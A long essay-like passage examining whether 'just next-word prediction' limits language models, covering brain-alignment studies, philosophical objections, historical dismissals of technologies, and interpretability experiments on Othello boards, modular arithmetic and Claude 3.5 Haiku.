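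Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit the brain data better, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks did not predict how well a model fit the data. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. But models with random parameters, which had not learned any language, also scored well above chance, so some of the match must come from the design of the network.

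In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that the brain predicts upcoming words. They first had people guess every word of a half-hour podcast from the words before it, collecting 50 guesses per word. On average, 28 percent of the guesses were right, whereas always guessing "the" would have scored 6 percent. The words that were easy or hard for people to predict were mostly the same for GPT-2. The researchers then played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons, without asking them to predict anything.

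The patients' brain activity contained information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. When GPT-2 guessed wrong, activity before the word fitted the wrong guess, and activity afterwards fitted the word the patient heard. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains, like language models, constantly predict the next word. But they also wrote that the models "simply echo the statistics of their input", and that the brain probably makes its predictions in a different way.

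In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) question what these correlations show. They measured how well 97 sets of internal numbers from various language programs matched brain scans. The match had a correlation of 0.85 with how well a set predicted the next word. But it also had a correlation of 0.78 with how useful the set was for reproducing the internal numbers of a program that translates English into German. By the same reasoning, the brain would be listening to English in order to translate it into German, but none of the people scanned spoke German fluently. Antonello and Huth think a simpler explanation is that these programs all pick up features of language that are useful for many tasks.

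They also compared the layers within GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so if brains represent such predictions, it should match them best, or at least explain something the other layers don't. In the small version of GPT-2, the ninth of twelve layers matched best and the last explained nothing extra. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models matched brains in Mandarin, English and French, but how surprising each word was did not explain which layers matched best.

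The early signals that Goldstein and colleagues found may reflect the relationship between neighbouring words rather than prediction by the brain. "Holmes" carries information about the "Sherlock" before it, so a formula that uses "Holmes" to predict earlier brain activity may be picking up the response to "Sherlock". Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything. The sound before a word also contained information about that word, and more of it when the word was predictable. This happened even with the podcast from the original study and after the corrections that Goldstein and colleagues had proposed. The same explanation might cover GPT-2's wrong guesses, because GPT-2 calculates those from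 the preceding words too.

Azizpour (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, found that the early signals remained after a correction for related words. If the brain were activating the word in advance, one would expect these signals to have a stable overlap with the signals after the word, but the study found none.

None of these critics thinks they have refuted predictive coding. Schönmann and colleagues point out that people's reading times and brain responses vary with how predictable a word is, which is good evidence that prediction plays some part in understanding language. But people's prediction may work differently from a model's. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) used brain scans of 304 people to test whether brains predict over several timescales at once. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*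 (2026) reports that they found predictions up to eight words ahead. Antonello and Huth doubt that such results can separate prediction from other uses of the same information.

Alexander's claim that people are predictors too is therefore plausible, but he states it more firmly than the evidence allows. The parity argument doesn't depend on it. Even if predictive coding turned out to be wrong, evolution would still be an example of a simple process that produced abilities quite unlike what it selects for.

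### Bender's answer

Altman's tweet, "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u", is a joking version of the parity argument, which requires only that the dull description fits people as well as models. The tweet could also mean that people are no more than models, and Bender objects to that claim.

In the interview that Bender and colleagues published, one interviewer repeated a philosophy professor's joke that he, too, thinks one word after another. Bender answered that people always experience the form of language together with its meaning. When they hear a sentence in a language they know, they immediately have ideas about what the speaker wanted to convey, whereas a language model's training text is only sequences of letters. This is a better objection than "just statistics" because it is about something specific that people have and text-only models lack. Whether this lack limits what a model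 can do depends on how much can be learned from form.

Bender also said that the tweet minimises what it is to be human so that Altman can make bigger claims about his products. She develops this point in her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, where she quotes Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who argue that comparing brains with computers understates the complexity of the human mind and overstates the wisdom of the computer. She worries about how this affects people, since being fully human includes having an inner life, a point of view and human rights.

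One of Bender's examples is a 2021 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, which uses the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts. Bender finds it dehumanising to compare deafblind people with a program because of their disability. Keller's case is also weak evidence about models, because she had touch, a body and a teacher who spelled words into her hand while she handled the things they named, and a text-only model has none of these.

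The parity argument uses only the fact that brains consist of parts that don't think. Someone can believe that people have inner lives and rights that no language model has, and still agree that "just arithmetic" is a bad reason to say a model will never prove a theorem.

### Searle's causal powers

Searle is harder to answer by comparing models with brains, because he agreed that brains are machines and that some machines can therefore think. He denied that running the right program is enough for a machine to think. In his view, brains understand because of the causal powers of their biology, just as photosynthesis depends on particular chemistry. A program only specifies formal steps, which many different materials could carry out.

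In the 1980 paper that introduced the Chinese Room, John Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves on water pipes in the same pattern in which a Chinese speaker's neurons fire. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that nobody should expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand, just as nobody expects a simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. He accepted that an artificial machine might think if it had causal powers equal to a brain's, but he did not identify those powers, so it is hard to test whether a machine has them.

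The rainstorm is a poor comparison for many of the tasks people want models to do. A simulated storm produces no water, but a program that simulates a mathematician writing a proof produces an actual proof, which anyone can check without knowing what wrote it. The water pipes would also give good answers in Chinese if they copied the speaker's brain closely enough. A critic who wants to use Searle's view to argue that programs can't do something would have to name a task and explain why a program without these biological powers must fail at it.

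### Differences in data, body and learning

People and language models differ most obviously in how much language they learn from. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a child takes in about 100 million words in a decade, or some 27,000 a day. Millière and Buckner report that, among models from 2023, the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Google's PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a child would need 270,000 years to hear PaLM 2's training text at that rate. In 2025, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion training tokens for its Qwen3 models, ten times as many as for PaLM 2.

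*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on 100 million words match brain recordings nearly as well as models trained on billions. But a model can match brain recordings without being very capable, and companies use trillions of tokens because the extra text makes their models more capable. If models need many more examples than people do, they should be weakest where few examples exist, such as in a language with little written text or a craft that people teach by demonstration. Children have help that a word count leaves out, including what evolution built into their brains and everything they see and touch.

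Brains also use much less energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, more than 350 times as much. The energy needed affects who can afford to build a model, but it doesn't limit what the model can do once it is built, and millions of people can then use the same one.

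A body lets a learner check its predictions against the physical world. Someone who wrongly expects a ball to roll uphill will see it roll down, and can push it again, harder, to see what happens. A model can't run such experiments during pretraining on text. It is scored on how well it predicts what people wrote, so a mistake that most writers share goes uncorrected. Text-trained models should therefore be better at explaining how to ride a bicycle than at controlling a robot that rides one. Training on images or on the results of running programs narrows this difference, but only for the parts of the world that those data cover.

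People also keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. Millière and Buckner describe a partial substitute called in-context learning. A user can put a few examples of a new task in the prompt, and the model will often follow the pattern. But its parameters don't change, and the next conversation starts without those examples. Many products now save notes and add them to later prompts. These notes may be enough for remembering a client's preferences, but they are less likely to replace the judgement an employee builds up over years. The lack of continued learning matters much less for a proof or a program that the model can finish within one session.

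Critics can make specific arguments from differences like these, because each suggests tasks at which a model should do badly. The parity argument gives no basis for predicting success or failure at any task. It applied equally to GPT-2, which was also a physical process made of simple parts but couldn't reliably add three and five.

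## The record of earlier claims that a technology lacked something essential

The comparison with brains doesn't predict what language models will be able to do, so some of their defenders turn to history. They argue that critics have often said a new machine lacked some essential quality, and the machine then did what they had ruled out, so people should discount similar claims about language models. The argument's strength depends on the examples and how people choose them. In several famous cases, the critics made a more careful claim than the version people repeat.

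### Machines that originate nothing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, which Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas about the engine, but she also warned that people who find they have overrated something new tend to undervalue it afterwards. In an earlier note, which the article *Note G* quotes, she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could process. She thought people would have to build the engine and try it to fully settle how much mathematics it could do.

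In his paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine did not rule out a machine that learns, because she was describing the evidence available to her. Turing added that the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine, including one that learns.

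Turing also discussed two variants of her objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from what they had been taught. The second was that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines surprised him often, because he had not worked out all the consequences of his own instructions. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next one. His example disproves the idea that programmers must know in advance what their programs will produce. But surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a pair of dice can also surprise people.

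Turing listed other things that people said a machine would never do, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly or enjoy strawberries and cream. People usually gave no support for these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the machines' limits came from their tiny memories. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were rare. Machines now routinely learn from experience, but no test of skill will settle whether a machine enjoys strawberries.

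### Newcomb's flying machine

The astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article on flying machines in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. In the later version in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he mentions that birds have something machines lack, muscle power under the direct control of nerves. But he relies more on a law of scaling. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. Newcomb could imagine a machine the size of a watch carrying a button around a room, but he doubted that any enlargement of it could carry a man.

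The law is correct, and Newcomb stated that it applies only to machines of the same design. He also knew that a wing can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine of twice the size has to fly only about 1.4 times as fast. He objected that the pilot of a fast machine would have no safe way to stop. He imagined a machine that had to move at several hundred feet per second to stay up, but the Wrights flew at roughly 50 feet per second through the air. They changed the design by using two large wings, one above the other, and bracing them with wires, which added strength for little weight.

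People usually quote Newcomb's statement that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and force could carry people long distances through the air. That sentence is in his 1906 book, *Side-Lights on Astronomy*. Newcomb explains in the preface that he took the chapter mainly from *The Independent* but partly from another magazine, so the sentence may not have been in the 1903 article. That article did include the scaling argument, according to a newspaper summary called *The Prospects for Flying*. After an aviator flew from St. Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted the sentence with "I consider" where the book has the milder "seems to the writer".

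Newcomb's wording on the more distant future also changed. Today in Science History quotes him as writing in the 1903 article, eight weeks before the first flight, that it was "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find forces that let people fly between continents. In the book, three years after the flight, he called this only "not impossible", so he had apparently become more doubtful.

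### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the progress for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost its last official game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

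Dreyfus's explanation was that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with each move a chess program looks ahead, so the program has to ignore most of them and will sometimes ignore the winning one. He thought human players have a "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of the whole board that draws their attention to the promising part, so they don't work through a list of continuations. He conceded that for chess the exponential growth was "only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle examine every continuation.

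In 1967 a program by MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt beat Dreyfus at chess. Thirty years later, as Standpoint recounts, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions per second and had nothing like fringe consciousness. Dreyfus was right that Simon's predicted date was much too early, but a machine could beat the world champion without the quality he thought was missing.

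Hubert Dreyfus put translation and riddles among the activities he called "totally intractable" for digital computers. He argued that a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings depend on theirs, so a program that has to settle each word before the others goes round in a circle. This was a good objection to programs that worked from explicit definitions and rules. But Dreyfus extended it to all digital computers, and a language model, which runs on one, avoids the circle by processing the words together without fixing definitions. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none exists.

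Douglas Hofstadter made a different forecast in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He expected that a program might one day beat anyone at chess, but only if it had general intelligence, and that it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Ernest Davis considers this forecast thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue could choose superb moves, but it couldn't answer the question of whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

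Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out where the program was weak, which the program could not do. Kasparov lost the rematch a year later, which removed that evidence. Davis had allowed for this by adding that a reasoner who can abstract would remain far more creative and adaptable even if it lost at chess, which is plausible but no longer a claim about chess.

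### The AI effect

People often stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it, which researchers call the AI effect. Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue is an example. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that it plays very good chess but asks "so what?", because it shows nothing about how people play. The best-known description of the effect comes from his 1979 book, which credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later wrote that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

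Turing had noticed the same thing decades earlier. He wrote that if someone describes how a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things, people are not impressed, because they feel that any mechanical method must be "rather base". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, gives another reason: people count a short flight as flight but call a little intelligence stupidity, so the first steps towards an intelligent machine will look like failures even if they are real progress.

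Defenders of AI often treat the effect as cheating, and it is unfair when a critic names a test, sees a machine pass it and then denies that it was ever a test. But sometimes the test really was a poor one. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that playing chess at the highest level required general intelligence, because the best players had all been people. Deep Blue showed that it didn't. Deciding that chess was a poor test of intelligence doesn't change how well the machine plays, but it is the right lesson to draw, provided that people are then less confident about the next test.

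### Perceptrons

Perceptrons are early neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. They attracted a lot of publicity as machines that could learn to recognise patterns. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) set out to prove what such networks can and cannot do. The book is the most instructive case in this history because its theorems were correct, but people wrongly applied them to other networks.

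A perceptron in their sense has a set of simple detectors. Each looks at part of a picture and reports 1 if it finds what it is looking for and 0 if it doesn't. The machine multiplies each report by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. With *φ*ᵢ(*X*) for the report of detector *i* on picture *X*, *w*ᵢ for its weight and *θ* for the threshold, the rule is

answer yes if and only if Σ *w*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*X*) > *θ*

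Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the detectors, so the limits depend on how much of the picture each detector covers. A detector that covered the whole picture might compute the answer by itself, and there would be no limit to prove.

The standard illustration is XOR, short for "exclusive or". There are two inputs, each on or off, and the machine should answer yes when exactly one of them is on. Suppose that each detector sees one input, and that the weights are *a* and *b*. The machine then has to meet four conditions:

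- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the answer should be no, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- With only the first on, the answer should be yes, so *a* > *θ*.
- With only the second on, the answer should be yes, so *b* > *θ*.
- With both on, the answer should be no, so *a* + *b* ≤ *θ*.

The second and third conditions together give *a* + *b* > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *a* + *b* > *θ*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

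One extra layer removes the problem. Let unit A turn on when at least one input is on, and unit B when both are. A perceptron can do each of these jobs. A final unit then subtracts B from A and answers yes if the result is more than 0.5:

| First input | Second input | Unit A | Unit B | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
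| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

XOR is a toy problem, but Minsky and Papert found the same difficulty in tasks that people wanted perceptrons to do, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece. One such figure has three long parallel lines and a short link at each end, with each link joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go to the same outer line, the other outer line is left separate, so the figure is in one piece only if one link goes up and the other goes down.

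Now suppose that every detector covers a small area, so that none covers both ends. When both links are at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the sum must be at or below the threshold. Moving only the left link down connects the figure, so the detectors near the left end must raise the sum above the threshold. Moving only the right link down also connects it, so the detectors near the right end must do the same. If both links move down, the detectors at each end receive the same input as when only that end's link moved, so the two increases add up. The sum is then higher still, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

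Larger detectors don't help much, because on a grid of 100 by 100 points, some of them would each have to look at many hundreds of points. But Minsky and Papert also found tasks that perceptrons do surprisingly well. A perceptron can check whether a figure is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, by looking at points three at a time. Papert later said that more than half of the book consisted of findings in the perceptron's favour.

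Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute more, but nobody in 1969 had a good way to train them. Their book's often-quoted judgment that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile" was an opinion rather than a theorem. O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, traces the words in the title to 1969 and calls them the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The quotation is genuine but incomplete. The longer passage on the quotation site Quotewise calls it an important research problem "to elucidate (or reject)" this judgment, and adds that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. The judgment was still wrong, and it rested on intuition, even though Papert had criticised Dreyfus only a year earlier for relying on what he could imagine.

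Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. The course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* describes how "single-layer perceptrons cannot compute XOR" had become "neural networks cannot compute XOR" by the time the claim reached funding agencies. Papert gives several reasons for the misreading. He admits that there was some hostility behind the book, and that it misled people by suggesting that these simple networks were central to the whole approach. He adds that money was at stake, and that AI researchers wanted to know which kind of machine was best at everything, so they read a study of what one kind could do as a judgment on all neural networks.

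In 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a collection by researchers who had kept working on neural networks, popularised a training method for networks with several layers. One of its small networks took 2,232 training steps to learn XOR, which has only four input combinations. Papert asked whether people should be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He preferred to ask which tasks such a network would learn quickly, and why. In 1988 he still considered the story of powerful new networks "seriously exaggerated". Minsky and Papert's proofs about single-layer machines do not apply to GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

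Papert questioned arguments that a system built from "nothing but" some simple ingredient can never get to language or general ideas. He and Minsky had worked with perceptrons for years, yet confirming or refuting a single intuition about them sometimes took years. He wondered how other people could be so sure about far more complicated systems. "Nothing but statistics" is an argument of this kind. The theorem about what a transformer can compute in one pass is much more like the theorems in *Perceptrons*, and people misuse it as they misused those if they apply it to a model that writes out its working.

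### Dismissals that nobody repeats

Stories like these are a poor guide to how often critics are wrong, because people retell an eminent person's error more often than a correct dismissal. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual-motion machines. It was right, but hardly anyone outside the history of science has heard of the decision. In his chapter, Newcomb also called it futile to build a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known material could resist the pressure of the air outside. That dismissal has been forgotten, though nobody has yet flown such a balloon.

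The same stories can support any cause. *The Impossible Flying Machine* retells Newcomb's mistake on a website named after a wheel that Johann Bessler exhibited in the early eighteenth century as a perpetual-motion machine. If Newcomb's error is a reason to believe in language models, it is an equally good reason to believe in Bessler's wheel. Dreyfus made a similar point by rewriting an optimistic passage about AI as if an alchemist had written it. The original argument was that nobody had proved that machines could not reach human intelligence, and a fifteenth-century alchemist could have correctly said the same about turning lead into gold.

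Sceptics can also be right about a technology for decades before they are proved wrong. By 1964, five US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, which Dreyfus called the field's "most unequivocal failure". In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, reported that human translators did the work better and more cheaply, and that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. Funding then largely stopped. The committee had judged the programs of its day correctly. A few systems later proved useful for narrow purposes such as weather bulletins, but fluent translation of ordinary text took about half a century and very different methods. Anyone who took the report to mean that machines would never translate well made the same mistake as the readers of *Perceptrons*.

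Some of the stories aren't true. Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, supposedly declared that everything that can be invented has been invented, but researchers have found no record that he did. Chemistry textbooks have often said that Friedrich Wöhler refuted vitalism, the belief that living things depend on a special vital force, by making urea in a laboratory in 1828. Historians such as Peter Ramberg dispute this account. Vitalism continued for decades, and Wöhler's contemporaries did not generally treat his result as the end of it. The story probably spread partly because it is a neat example of a claim about a missing essence being refuted.

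### How much a dismissal should change one's mind

To learn anything from the fact that critics dismissed a technology, one has to compare how often they dismissed the successes with how often they dismissed the failures. Suppose that people said of 60 percent of the technologies that later succeeded, and of 50 percent of those that failed, that something essential was missing. Nobody has counted, so these figures are only an illustration. Among 100 successes and 100 failures, 60 of the successes and 50 of the failures then met with such a dismissal. If all one knows about a technology is that critics dismissed it in this way, the chance that it will succeed is

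60 / (60 + 50) ≈ 55 percent

Without the dismissal, the chance was 50 percent. For a technology that starts with a 10 percent chance, the same dismissal would raise it to just under 12 percent.

A collection of famous mistakes contains only examples from the 60 dismissed technologies that succeeded. If critics had dismissed 90 of the 100 failures, the collection would look the same, but a dismissed technology's chance of success would be 60 / (60 + 90), or 40 percent, and a dismissal would be a reason for doubt. More anecdotes about successful inventions can't show how often critics dismissed technologies that failed.

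The reason for dismissing a technology can matter much more than the fact that someone dismissed it. Suppose people had raised one kind of objection, such as a careful calculation that a machine would have to create energy, against 1 technology that succeeded and 20 that failed. The chance of success after such an objection would be 1 in 21, or about 5 percent.

### Obstacles and essences

Some critics named an obstacle that others could measure, such as the load on each square foot of wing, the pressure on a balloon's shell or the number of points a detector has to take input from. Such an objection can still fail, but engineers can see from it what they would have to change and tell when they have succeeded. How far we can trust it depends on how many designs it covers. The conservation of energy covers every possible arrangement of wheels and weights, so no inventor can get around it by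 rearranging them. Newcomb's scaling law covered only enlarged copies of a single machine, and the XOR proof covered only single-layer networks, and people got around both with designs they did not cover.

Others named a quality the machine lacked, such as muscular force, fringe consciousness or general intelligence, but didn't explain how much of it the task required or why nothing else would do. Engineers usually refuted them by building a machine that did the task without that quality. Aircraft fly without muscles, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without general intelligence. These critics were often right that the machine lacked the quality, but wrong to conclude that it couldn't do the task.

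The claim that a language model has no access to meaning is about a quality in this sense. Bender and Koller made it testable with their prediction about simple sums, which GPT-3 proved wrong. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is about a measurable rate, so his critics could look for ways to lower it, just as the Wrights could look for a wing that worked at lower speed.

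## Evidence from inside the models

Critics and defenders of language models disagree about what training leaves in the network. It might leave only surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which, or it might also leave structures that track what the text is about, such as where the pieces stand in a game. Researchers can investigate this directly because they can record and change any number inside a running model.

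The structure researchers look for is often called a world model. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), they have converged on a working definition of it as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. For a list of chess moves, the hidden state is the position on the board.

### Reading information out and changing it

A model's activations are the numbers that its layers compute for each token. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from those activations. To test whether a chess model tracks the white queen's position, they could run thousands of games through it, record the activations after each move, and train a probe on some of the recordings to predict the queen's square. If the probe then predicts the square correctly in games it was not trained on, the activations contain information about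 the queen's position.

Probing can mislead in two ways. A powerful probe may itself compute the queen's square from traces of the earlier moves, so researchers compare the result with that of the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The model may also carry information that it doesn't use. A program could learn to tell from handwriting whether the writer is left-handed, but writers don't use that fact to choose their words.

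To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change its activations partway through the calculation, let the rest of the network run and look at the output. They may rewrite one piece of information, switch off a group of neurons, or insert activations from a different input, which is called patching. If they change where a chess model represents the queen as being on the board, its predicted moves should become legal for the new position, not just get worse. A successful intervention shows only that the model uses the information for that task.

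### A board that nobody described

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares such as "E3". It was not given the board, the rules, or any indication of which squares are neighbours.

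On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a model after removing every game that begins with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, while the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters was wrong about 26 percent of the time. To intervene, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified one square differently. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because the network partly restored the original board from information they hadn't changed.

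Changing one square changes which moves are legal. Judged against the altered board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. In the half of the 2,000 test cases where the altered board could never arise in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Statistics about which moves follow which don't cover impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that the model works out legal moves from an internal board.

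A simpler kind of probe, which could only take weighted sums of the activations, had been wrong at least 20 percent of the time, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model did not store the board in a simple form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that it did. The model records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so this presumably saves the model from learning them twice. Using these labels, researchers could control the model's predictions by adding lists of numbers to its activations or subtracting them.

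Other networks show similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features. Adam Karvonen (2024) found that a model trained on records of human chess games represented the board internally, along with an estimate of the players' skill. When he increased this estimate, the model won up to 2.6 times as often. It had apparently been matching the players' estimated skill, though it could play better.

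These experiments refute the general claim that next-token prediction can produce only surface patterns. But board games have a few exact rules, and a list of moves fully determines the position. Web text is much messier, so a model may learn far less structure from it.

### Addition as rotation

Othello shows what a model can keep track of, and in a simpler case researchers have worked out a model's whole calculation. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate token, so the model wasn't told that 5 comes after 4.

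The trained model turned numbers into angles. A clock with seven hours is enough to show how this works. Each hour is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4:

1. The model represents 5 as an angle of 257.1 degrees and 4 as one of 205.7 degrees, by storing the sine and cosine of each.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar one for the sine. This gives the sine and cosine of 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees.
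3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(102.9° − *c* × 51.4°). The score is highest when the two angles are equal, which happens at *c* = 2.

One set of angles gives some wrong answers fairly high scores. The model therefore repeats the calculation with angles that grow at a different speed and adds the scores. In this example, the second set has angles twice as large:

| Possible answer | Score from the first angles | Score from the doubled angles | Total |
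|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With 113 hours, any single set of angles would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. The model used five sets, each of which gives high scores to different wrong answers.

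Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five sets made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else from the output improved them, cutting the loss by 70 percent. Removing all the sines and cosines that the output depends on raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

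At first, the model memorised the training pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly improved and got nearly all the unseen pairs right, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been developing since about pass 1,400, but the memorised answers had masked it. A penalty on large parameters then removed the memorised answers, because the rotation method needed smaller parameters. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks only memorised. The same network, trained on the same examples, can therefore end up either looking up answers or calculating them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that training settings can also change which method a network learns.

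*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply on a clock face turn multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. On a seven-hour clock, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. The powers repeat after every six, so 3⁹ is the same as 3³, or 6. Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 5 × 4 = 20, which is 6 on that clock. Multiplication had looked like a counterexample because researchers found a jumble of all possible frequencies inside the networks, which suggested a less orderly method. The paper shows that the jumble came from using a tool designed for addition.

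As with the Othello board, researchers had missed a simple structure because they looked for it in the wrong form. So a failed search is weak evidence that a model contains only surface patterns.

### Rhymes and sums in a commercial model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied similar methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", which tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a place. They traced which features influenced which others for a given prompt, then tested the results by changing the features in the original model.

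Researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model produced the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". In a test on other poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 percent of the time. A model that outputs one word at a time can therefore choose earlier words to fit a later one.

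Lindsey and colleagues found that the model computed 36 + 59 with two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked only on the last digits, using a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The model used the same stored fact in text that didn't look like arithmetic, for example to work out the year of a journal volume from the year the journal began.

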